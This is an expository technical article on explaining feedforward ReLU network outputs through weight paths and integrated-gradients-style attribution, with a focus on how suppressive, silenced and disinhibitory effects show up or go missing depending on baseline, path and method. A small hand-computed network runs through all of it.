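# Path-based explanation of feedforward network outputs, including suppressive effects

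## Paths of weights and the ways a unit can be suppressed

A feedforward neural network computes in one direction, from its inputs through layers of units to an output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. The units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units. Since every step is arithmetic, anyone who has the weights can work out how a particular input led to a particular output. Path-based explanation follows each chain of connections from an input to the output and calculates how much that chain added or subtracted. Chains that subtract are harder to track than chains that add, and when suppression is strong enough, the calculation can omit it entirely.

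### From gates to a sum over paths

Call a unit's weighted sum plus bias its pre-activation, z. The most common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes z on if z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write this as a product:

ReLU(z) = z · G(z), where G(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 if not.

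G is the unit's gate, which passes the pre-activation through unchanged when open and outputs zero when closed. Rewriting the function this way doesn't change its output, but it puts all of the network's nonlinearity in the gates. Once we know which gates are open for a given input, we can compute the network's output using only multiplication and addition.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Weight wⱼᵢ connects input xᵢ to hidden unit j, which has bias bⱼ, and weight vⱼ connects unit j to the output y, which has its own bias c. Then

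y = Σⱼ vⱼ Gⱼ (Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ) + c,

and multiplying out the bracket gives

y = Σᵢⱼ xᵢ wⱼᵢ vⱼ Gⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼ vⱼ Gⱼ + c.

Each term of the first sum belongs to one route, from input i through unit j to the output. For a deeper network we substitute the same expression into the next layer and multiply out again, and each extra layer adds one weight and one gate to every term. The output of the whole network is therefore a sum over weight paths, where a weight path is a chain of connected units with one unit in each layer, and each path contributes

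starting value × product of the weights along the path × product of the gates along the path.

The last factor is 1 if every gate on the path is open. A single closed gate removes the path from the sum.

The sum over paths must also account for biases. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate sum for each layer's biases, because a path that begins at a bias in the third layer passes through no gates in the first two. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) instead treats each bias as the weight on an extra input whose value is always 1, which turns bias paths into ordinary ones. The two conventions give the same total.

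*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) already described ReLU networks through "path-sums", where the weight of a path is the product of the weights on its edges. Lakshminarayanan and Singh stated the identity for fully connected networks without biases. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended it to networks with biases, skip connections (links that jump over layers) and max-pooling units, which output their largest input. A path through a max-pooling unit stays open only if it arrives from that largest input. Their framework leaves out attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, so as it stands it does not cover transformer language models.

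The sum is exact, but it has too many terms to write out for any sizeable network. A network with n inputs and k hidden layers of w units each has n·wᵏ paths from the inputs alone. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network that is small by current standards, with 784 inputs and 128 units per layer.

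### A network small enough to compute by hand

Two inputs, two hidden units and no biases are enough to show every kind of suppression that matters for path sums:

h = ReLU(3a − b)

g = ReLU(a − 2b)

y = h − 2g

Set a = b = 1. The pre-activation of h is 3 − 1 = 2, so its gate is open and h = 2. The pre-activation of g is 1 − 2 = −1, so its gate is closed and g = 0. The output is y = 2. The network has four weight paths.

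| Weight path | Product of weights | Gate at a = b = 1 | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → h → y | 3 × 1 = 3 | open | +3 |
| b → h → y | −1 × 1 = −1 | open | −1 |
| a → g → y | 1 × −2 = −2 | closed | 0 |
| b → g → y | −2 × −2 = 4 | closed | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, as they must.

Biases would add further rows, which can matter a good deal. Lim and colleagues work through a network whose two first-layer units have pre-activations x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 4. A second-layer unit computes the first unit's value minus the second's, plus 2, and the output is that result minus 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the hidden units take the values 3, 1 and 4, and the output is 3. Split into single paths, the inputs contribute −1 and +4 through one first-layer unit and −1 and −4 through the other, for a total of −2. The biases contribute +4, +2 and −1, so listing only the input paths would give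 the wrong sign for the output.

A more serious limitation is that the gates depend on the input. Gonon and colleagues show that the gate factors are piecewise constant, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and within each region the same paths are open and the output is linear. In the small network, the region containing a = b = 1 has y = 3a − b. Where a is positive and greater than 2b, g is also active and y = a + 3b, so the coefficient of b changes from −1 to +3 across the boundary. The path sum at one input therefore correctly describes the arithmetic at that input, but it can be a poor guide to what would happen if the input changed.

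Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of what a network learns is in its gates. They split an image classification network into two copies, one that supplied the gates and another that supplied the weights. When they froze gates taken from late in ordinary training and trained new weights from a random start, the result generalised as well as a standard ReLU network. With gates taken from early in training, it generalised markedly worse. They conclude that the gates store almost all of the learned information. If that is roughly right, an explanation that takes the gates as given and only divides credit among the open paths leaves much of what the network learned unexplained.

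### The other meaning of "path"

In much of the literature, the path in "path attribution" is a curve through the space of possible inputs rather than a chain of units. This curve, called the integration path, runs from a comparison input (the baseline) to the actual input, and the method sums gradients along it. Integrated gradients, the best-known method of this type, uses a straight line.

The small network's wiring determines its four weight paths. The analyst chooses the integration path, which could go from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1 in a straight line through a = b = ½, raise a to 1 first and then b, or take any of infinitely many other routes. Every point on an integration path is a complete input that one could run through the whole network.

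These are easy to mix up because some methods use both. Liu and colleagues define the contribution of a chain of neurons as the product of the gradients from each neuron to the next, integrated along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and they call both the chain and the line a "path". Lim and colleagues use "path" for any connected set of hidden units, which may include several units from the same layer. Their "one-way complete path" corresponds to a weight path.

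### Three ways to suppress

Negative weights can act on a unit that stays on, switch a unit off, or matter because the feature they respond to is absent. The path sum treats these three cases very differently.

At a = b = 1, input b lowers the pre-activation of h from 3 to 2. The gate of h stays open, and the table shows the effect as a contribution of −1. This negative contribution to an active unit causes no trouble as long as the presented result keeps the minus sign.

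Input a pushes the pre-activation of unit g up by 1 and input b pushes it down by 2, so g's gate closes. Without b, g would be 1 and would subtract 2 from the output. This makes g a silenced unit, meaning one that would be active if suppressive input did not hold it at zero. Setting b to 0 and leaving a at 1 gives h = 3, g = 1 and y = 1. The presence of b therefore raises the output from 1 to 2, even though the only open path from b has a contribution of −1. As b increases from 0, the output rises by 3 per unit of b until b = ½, where y = 2.5 and g shuts off. It then falls by 1 per unit of b, reaching 2 at b = 1. The two results differ because the path sum at b = 1 reflects only the second stretch.

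A unit can output zero without being suppressed. When a = 0 and b = 1, the pre-activation of g is −2, but removing b would only raise it to 0, so b has no activity to suppress. Identifying suppression requires working out what the unit would have done without it, which the unit's output alone doesn't show.

When a ReLU unit is off, its pre-activation measures how much suppression would have to be removed before the unit turned back on. For g at a = b = 1, b would have to fall below ½. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), which studies what inhibits the features of an image classifier, raises a fair doubt about the use of knowing that an image drives a unit far below zero, since ReLU treats positive and negative pre-activations asymmetrically. Pre-activations of −1 and −100 both become 0, so the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is therefore useless for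 reproducing this particular output, but useful for explaining what keeps the unit off.

Take a = 1 and b = 0 as the input. Both hidden units are on, and every path from b starts with the value 0, so b contributes nothing. Yet if b were present, h would be 2 instead of 3, and g would be inactive. *What is Missing?* (2026) calls this kind of dependence an encoded absence, meaning that a neuron's activation relies on some concept not being there. According to the paper, the standard method of searching for the input that activates a neuron most cannot reveal such a concept, because that input will contain as little of it as possible. The paper proposes also searching for the input that gives the lowest pre-activation.

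Absences are difficult to use in an explanation because any input lacks many things, most of them irrelevant. The absence of b is relevant because b has negative weights into h and g. The weights show this, as do the contributions on inputs where b is present, but the contributions for a = 1, b = 0 do not. The absence of a suppressor also doesn't always raise the output. Here, without b to suppress it, g lowers y, which would be higher if b were 1.

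### Disinhibition and the sign rule

The sign of a product depends on how many of its factors are negative, so an open weight path with a positive starting value raises the output if it has an even number of negative weights and lowers it if the number is odd. A negative starting value reverses both effects. In the network of Lim and colleagues, for example, a bias of −4 passes through one negative weight and contributes +4. This reversal cannot happen on paths that start at a hidden ReLU unit, because the unit cannot output a negative number.

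A path with no negative weights is excitatory, while a path with two is disinhibitory, meaning that it raises the output by suppressing a unit that would have lowered it. In the small network, b → g → y is a disinhibitory path. Its effect is visible for inputs that leave g on, such as a = 3 and b = 1, which give h = 8, g = 1 and y = 6. Here a contributes +9 through h and −6 through g, and b contributes −1 through h and +4 through g, so b adds 3 overall.

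The word comes from neuroscience. *Feedforward Architectures Driven by Inhibitory Interactions* (2017) describes circuits in which some inhibitory neurons act on other inhibitory neurons that normally suppress excitatory ones, so the excitatory neurons fire more. In its model, the inhibitory neurons of one layer mainly target the inhibitory neurons of the next. Each neuron in that setting is either excitatory or inhibitory, but a unit in an ordinary artificial network can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to another. Liu and colleagues therefore treat excitation and inhibition as properties of paths, not units. Both inputs of the small network illustrate this. For example, b can be called "suppressive" only with respect to a specific path or its net effect on y.

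The sign rule assumes that the gates stay fixed, which causes the most trouble for disinhibition. If a stays at 3 while b rises from 1 towards 1.5, the contribution of b → g → y grows from +4 towards +6 and g shrinks towards zero. At b = 1.5 the gate closes, and that contribution disappears together with the −6 from a. These cancel, so the output passes through 7.5 without a jump. But the total for b drops from almost +4.5 to −1.5, because the path sum includes b's disinhibiting effect only while g is still active.

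### A car detector

Suppression can also make a unit selective. In a well-known early example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1, an image classification network, to features in the layers before it. The unit responds to car windows at the top of the image patch it covers and to wheels at the bottom. Liu and colleagues, citing this work, write that the same features inhibit the unit when they appear in the opposite positions.

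This is possible because the network is convolutional, so a unit has a separate weight for each earlier feature at each position in its patch. A wheel feature can have a positive weight at the bottom and a negative one at the top. With only the positive weights, the unit would still activate for wheels and windows in the right places, but it might also activate for a picture that had them everywhere. The negative weights lower the unit's input when these features appear in the wrong places.

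Many of the units in *Zoom In* sit behind a narrow intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues display the weights multiplied out across it, which, as they acknowledge, ignores one ReLU. In terms of the path sum, they show the products of weights along short paths without the gate. These products are good evidence of how the network is wired, but weaker evidence of which of those paths are open for a particular photograph.

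A photograph of an ordinary upright car has no wheels near the top, so the wheel features there are at or close to zero, and the negative paths that start from them contribute almost nothing. The path sum for the photograph attributes the unit's output to the wheels below and the windows above. It hardly reflects the weights that make the unit detect cars rather than wheels and windows in any arrangement.

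## Choosing the output and the comparison input

The path sum divides up a single number, y, at a single input. To do the same for a real network, an analyst must first choose which number to explain and which other input to compare the actual one with. Either choice can reverse the sign of a suppressive input's contribution, whichever method the analyst then uses.

### The number to explain

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, takes the logit of one class as the output to explain. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) instead assumes an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. These choices can give different explanations, because a class's probability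 also rises when another class's logit falls.

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it measures how probable one class is relative to the other. Suppose the small network has a second output for a rival class, r = −3b. When the inputs change from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1, b contributes −1 to y and −3 to r, so it contributes +2 to y − r. Input b therefore lowers the first class's logit but raises that class's probability relative to the rival's. An input that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to the difference.

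In trained networks, a neuron's contribution also depends on which output is being explained. Liu and colleagues found a neuron in a digit classifier that is highly active on images of a 3 but contributes little net to the logit for 3. In other cases, its net contribution is large, and it is positive for the 9 logit and negative for the 8 logit.

Object detectors have different types of output. For each object, the detector DETR gives a class score and four coordinates of a box around it. Some methods merge the explanations of all five outputs into one picture. Cui and Fan (2026) reject this in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* because each explanation applies to only one output.

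The number being explained can also be a hidden unit's value. Unit g outputs 0 both at a = b = 0 and at a = b = 1, so there is no change in its output to attribute, but its pre-activation falls from 0 to −1. For a unit that is off, the pre-activation is usually the better value to explain.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the input's distance from its baseline value is an obvious way to estimate its contribution, and for a linear function it is exact. Sundararajan and colleagues show how it can fail, using a network with one input and one hidden unit:

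f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the output is saturated and the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

In this example, saturation is a case of disinhibition. The hidden unit has a bias of 1 and a negative weight to the output, and x turns it off. Once the unit is off, the path sum attributes the whole output to the output's own bias and none of it to x.

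Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. For input i, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the chosen output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change. In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calculations at 20 to 300.

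They argue for the method from axioms, meaning properties that any attribution ought to have:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Dummy: an input that F does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if F is a weighted sum of two other functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This is what justified subtracting b's contribution to r from its contribution to y.
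- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their units are connected.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes F, they get equal attributions, provided they have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the actual input.

Implementation invariance is a drawback for path-based explanation. If two networks compute the same function through quite different hidden units, their integrated gradients will be identical. Telling the networks apart requires a method such as conductance, which divides each attribution among the hidden units.

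The original proof of completeness assumed that the gradient exists at almost every point of the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that it must also exist at almost every point of the line itself. The small network breaks this second condition at a = 2, b = 1. On the line from (0, 0) to this input, a is always twice b, so the pre-activation of g stays at 0, where a ReLU has no gradient. Software has to assume some slope there. A slope of 0 gives attributions of +6 for a and −1 for b, while a slope of 1 gives +2 for a and +3 for b. Both pairs add up to the correct output of 5, so checking the total would not reveal that the sign of b's attribution depends on a programming convention.

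### The uniqueness dispute

A path method is any method that sums gradients along an integration path, which need not be straight. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about path methods that are false as stated. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

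Symmetry constrains the path only when two inputs have equal values at both ends. Lerma and Lucas therefore constructed a path that is straight in that case and generally curved otherwise. The resulting method satisfies the axiom but is not integrated gradients. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line for it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a more practical method, which chooses its path according to the network's gradients. It includes a proof that interchangeable inputs with equal endpoints start together and change at the same rate, so this path also preserves symmetry. The original uniqueness claim still appears, for example in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

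The claim about path methods fails because it relied on a cost-sharing theorem that doesn't allow for suppression. In that theorem, the function is the cost of a project and the inputs are the demands of its participants. More demand never makes the project cheaper, so no participant's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be able to go negative. Once negative attributions are allowed, attributions along paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, but the theorem covers only paths on which each input moves in one direction.

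For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path could go around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then pass through (1, 0) again and end at (1, 1). During the loop, x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1, which lowers the output by 1. The final attributions are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. They correctly sum to 1, the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but x₁ has a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output.

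Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output, no input may get a negative attribution. They prove that a method satisfying completeness, dummy, linearity and this axiom must be a weighted average of one-directional path methods. Integrated gradients fits this description, but so do Shapley values, which are computed by switching inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders.

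*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Its first result covers methods that use a single path on which no input reverses direction. It adds affine scale invariance to symmetry, requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions. If all the inputs change, we can therefore rescale each one to go from 0 to 1. The inputs then have the same start and end values, so by symmetry they must move together, and undoing the rescaling gives a straight line.

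The other three results don't assume a path at all:

- The second combines linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance with proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's share must be proportional to its size.
- The third combines linearity, completeness and dummy with symmetric monotonicity. Roughly, an input to which the output is everywhere more sensitive must get more credit per unit of change, even in a comparison between two networks. For ReLU networks it also needs non-decreasing positivity, or a version of monotonicity that works without derivatives.
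- The fourth specifies how to divide products and requires the attributions of polynomial approximations to converge to those of the function itself. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100 parts out of 101, whereas Shapley values give each input half. This result covers smooth functions, not ReLU networks.

These theorems repair the mathematics, but the added axioms are less obvious than the original ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best. The theorems also assume a given baseline, so they can't settle disagreements caused by different baseline choices.

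### How the baseline changes the sign of b

In the small network, a and b stay equal along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to a = b = 1, so h is on, g is off, and the gradient is 3 for a and −1 for b throughout. Integrated gradients therefore gives +3 for a and −1 for b, the same as the path sum.

This agreement arises because, in a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales every pre-activation by the same number, so no gate changes on the straight line from zero to the actual input. A unit that is silenced at the actual input is off all along that line, so integrated gradients from a zero baseline misses it completely.

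With (1, 0) as the baseline, the attributions measure what b adds when a is already present. The line now crosses b = ½, where g shuts off, so b's attribution is the rise before that point minus the fall after it, 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = +1. Input a does not change along the line, so it gets 0.

Shapley values give a third answer. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

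where S runs over all sets of the other inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders. If a comes first, it takes y from 0 to 1, and b then takes it from 1 to 2. If b comes first, it leaves y at 0, and a then takes it to 2. The averages are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

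| Method and baseline | Change in y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 to 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 1 to 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 to 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0 to 2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Every row adds up correctly, but b's contribution is negative, positive or zero depending on the question. It is −1 if we ask why y is 2 rather than the 3 that a would supply through h, and +1 if we ask what would happen to y without b, which includes the return of g.

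If neither input ever decreases along the path from (0, 0), b's attribution can be anything from −1 to +1, depending on the path. The straight line gives −1, and raising a first and then b gives +1.

Sundararajan and colleagues noted a milder disagreement of this sort. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They object more firmly to Shapley values on practical grounds. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, far too many to try every order, and inputs that are part baseline and part real may not resemble anything in the training data.

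The definition of an absent input also matters. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing it with a reference value and averaging over the values it tends to have given the inputs that are present. These agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose b always equals a in the data. Under the second definition, a and b then get equal Shapley values despite their very different weights, because knowing either input determines the other.

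### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition, so that the attributions explain the output itself rather than a difference. Cui and Fan disagree. Given a black image, DETR still produces boxes and class scores, and there is no easy way to find an input that makes all its outputs zero. They choose the baseline from the input alone, allow any image, and explain the difference between the two outputs. This keeps all the axioms and makes explicit what is being explained. They also propose judging an explanation by how closely its attributions add up to that difference. This test is too weak, since all four rows of the table pass it.

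*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise sees an advantage in explicit baselines because they make the question clear, but warns against baselines that are physically impossible. For example, a system may never be in its mean state, so using that state as the baseline can cause trouble for a network trained on realistic states. The line between two realistic endpoints may also pass through unrealistic states.

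Integrated gradients always assigns zero to an input that equals its baseline value. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a photograph of a blackbird, where a black baseline gives no credit to the black pixels that identify the bird. For the same reason, a zero baseline can't show that the absence of b matters at a = 1, b = 0. With (1, 1) as the baseline, b gets −1, because removing it lowers y from 2 to 1.

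Some methods average over many baselines to avoid depending on one. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness then holds relative to the average output over those baselines. But averaging can hide the fact that different baselines give different attributions. In the small network, giving (0, 0) and (1, 0) equal weight makes b's attribution exactly zero, as if b had no effect.

### Choosing an integration path

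*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several alternatives to the straight-line path. Guided integrated gradients changes the inputs with small gradients first, to avoid noisy regions, while IG² follows steep gradients to avoid saturated ones. Both paths depend on the network, so these methods lose linearity. The sum of two networks has its own path, which may differ from the path of either network. The attributions for a logit difference may therefore not equal the difference between the attributions for each logit.

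Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. This preserves linearity, but a pixel can become brighter and then darker, so non-decreasing positivity can fail. Other methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. *FRInGe* (2026) tests a version that follows a path between reconstructions of the two images and averages gradients of a probability, so the scores don't necessarily add up to the change in the original logit.

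*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the path to represent causal relations among the inputs. If one gene regulates another, part of the second gene's attribution passes to the first. In a synthetic test with known causal effects, the method matched the accuracy of a causal version of Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. It does not satisfy the dummy axiom, because a gene that the network ignores can get credit through one that it uses. In the small network, if input a completely determined input b, so that b = a, then a would get +2 and b would get 0 with (0, 0) as the comparison input. Those attributions could be right for the system that produced the data, but they would hide the network's negative weight from b to h.

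Another approach keeps the straight line and changes how each step divides the credit. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, give input i a share of

wᵢ = exp(dᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ²/τ)

of the output change at each step, where dᵢ is the gradient for input i and τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Across a range of image classifiers, the attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method. Tests of whether the highest-scoring pixels matter to the prediction showed an average lead of only 0.44%.

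The shares are positive and add up to 1, so completeness holds. But squaring the gradient discards its sign, so at each step every input gets a score with the same sign as the change in output. This makes the method unsuitable for finding suppressive effects, however stable the resulting images are. With τ = 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective across several models, b gets +0.13 instead of −1 on the path from (0, 0). On the path from (1, 0), a gets −0.37 even though it has the same value at both ends. Dummy fails because an input with a gradient of zero still has a positive share, and linearity fails because the shares depend on the squared gradients of the whole function.

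In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) present Reveal-IG, a method that does better on signs. It replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution over inputs, which starts broad and narrows around the actual input. It then divides the change in the average output among the input features. Murphy and Shrestha tested how well the signed scores of random sets of pixels predicted the change in a logit when those pixels were removed. On the ResNet-50 image classifier, Reveal-IG clearly led with 0.080, compared with 0.036 for the next-best method and 0.020 for integrated gradients, although all the scores were low. On three tabular datasets, an approximation to Shapley values did slightly better than Reveal-IG in a test of signs.

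Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as integrated gradients on images and about a thousand times as long on one of the tabular datasets. Because its final distribution still has some spread, its scores add up to a change in the average output, so it lacks exact completeness for the output at the actual input.

Murphy and Shrestha aim partly to reduce what they call shadows. A bump in the output that is far from the actual input, but on the line from the baseline, can strongly affect integrated gradients. This is a reasonable complaint when the question is about the network's behaviour near the input. However, a silenced unit may be active only on the distant part of the line. On the line from (1, 0), b's attribution is positive only because of the stretch below b = ½, where g is still on.

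Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines at random from the line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this is equivalent to giving less weight to gradients near the original baseline. With uniform sampling, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input, and the variance due to random gradient noise falls to a third. But the scores also shrink. For a linear function they halve, so the standard deviation of the noise relative to the score rises by about 15%.

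The scores also no longer satisfy completeness in its usual form, because they add up to the output minus its average along the line. In the small network, starting from (1, 0), the two stretches now contribute 3 × ⅛ and −1 × ⅜, which cancel. The method therefore gives b a score of zero, although adding b doubled the output.

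## Scoring each path through the hidden units

When a is already present, integrated gradients gives b a score of +1. This score sums b's effects through h and g, so it can't show that b lowers y through one and raises it through the other. Separating these effects requires a score for each weight path. Researchers computed such scores long before integrated gradients existed, but they used only the weights.

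### Scores from weights alone

The simplest score for a path is the product of its weights. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews ways of turning trained networks into if-then rules, a line of work that began in 1988. The causal index, one tool from this work, adds up the products for all the paths from an input to an output. Its sign is meant to show whether the output rises or falls as that input increases.

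The connection weights method, which Olden and colleagues published in 2004, uses the same sum. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes, the calculation leaves out every bias and activation function, so each input gets one score for the whole network, regardless of the data. In the small network, a gets 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, and b gets −1 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) = 3. These are the slopes of y where both hidden units are on. At a = b = 1, g is off and the slopes are 3 and −1, so b's score has the wrong sign. A local version multiplies each score by the input's value. At a = b = 1, the results add up to 4, but the output is 2.

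Other early scores discard signs altogether. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) gives Garson's 1991 score for input i as

cᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wⱼᵢ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ vⱼ| ).

In this form, the output weight vⱼ is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The small network's scores are about 1.08 for a and 0.92 for b, and they would not change if g's weight to the output were −0.002 instead of −2.

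*Explaining ANN-modeled fMRI Data with Path-Weights and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* takes the absolute value of each path's product and adds these up for each input. Under this rule, a and b both get 5. The paper tests the rule on a network that identifies which of five body parts a person is moving, using 46 features extracted from brain scans. The five highest-scoring inputs were the same as those from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output's score back through the layers. But the relevance scores were also converted to absolute values before the comparison, so the agreement doesn't provide evidence about which inputs were suppressive.

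Weight products are even less reliable in deep networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that researchers developed these scores for networks with one hidden layer, and that a unit's outgoing weights indicate little about its importance when the unit is inactive. In a deep network, the path with the largest product may pass through units that are never active at the same time.

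### One integral for each weight path

Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes the gates into account by starting from integrated gradients. The attributions of all the inputs add up to the change in output, and each attribution contains the derivative of the output with respect to one input. By the chain rule, that derivative is itself a sum over weight paths. With one hidden layer,

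∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the value of hidden unit j. Substituting this into the formula for integrated gradients and moving the sum outside the integral gives

y(x) − y(x′) = Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ) dα.

Each term on the right is the contribution of one weight path, from input i through unit j to the output. Each additional layer adds another derivative to the product.

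In a ReLU network, each of these derivatives is a weight times a gate. The weights stay constant along the integration path, so they come out of the integral, and a weight path contributes

change in the input × product of the weights × share of the integration path on which all its gates are open.

The plain path sum has the same form, but it uses the input's value instead of its change, and a factor of 0 or 1 instead of the share. Biases have no terms of their own in the change-based score because they are the same at the baseline and the actual input, though they still affect where the gates open and close.

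For the small network at a = b = 1, three baselines give these contributions:

| Weight path | From (0, 0) | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → h → y | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| b → h → y | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| a → g → y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b → g → y | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Change in y | +2 | +1 | +2 |

From (1, 0), unit h is on along the whole line, so b contributes −1 through h. Unit g is on for the first half of the line, so b contributes 1 × 4 × ½ = +2 through g. The +1 from integrated gradients therefore combines a suppressive effect on h with a larger disinhibiting effect through g. From (0, 0), the contributions are the same as in the plain path sum, so scoring each path separately doesn't reveal the silenced unit.

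In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already derived an equivalent of this formula from the chain rule and required the scores of an input's paths to add up to the input's total influence. Liu and colleagues extend this additivity to any part of a network and add an exact search for the strongest paths.

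### From paths to units

Adding up the contributions of all the paths from an input gives its integrated-gradients attribution. Adding up those of all the paths through a hidden unit gives the unit's conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define as

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

The conductances of the units in any one layer add up to the change in output. The small network's output is linear in its hidden units, so each unit's conductance is its change in value times its output weight. On the path from (1, 0), h falls from 3 to 2 with a weight of 1, giving a conductance of −1, and g falls from 1 to 0 with a weight of −2, giving a conductance of +2.

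Conductance thus gives g a positive score for falling to zero, which simpler measures do not. The unit's value times its gradient is zero because its value is zero. Internal influence, which averages the gradient of the output with respect to the unit along the integration path, is −2 for g. This has the wrong sign because the average ignores whether g rose or fell. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a similar counterexample and report that such sign errors also occur in a trained sentiment classifier.

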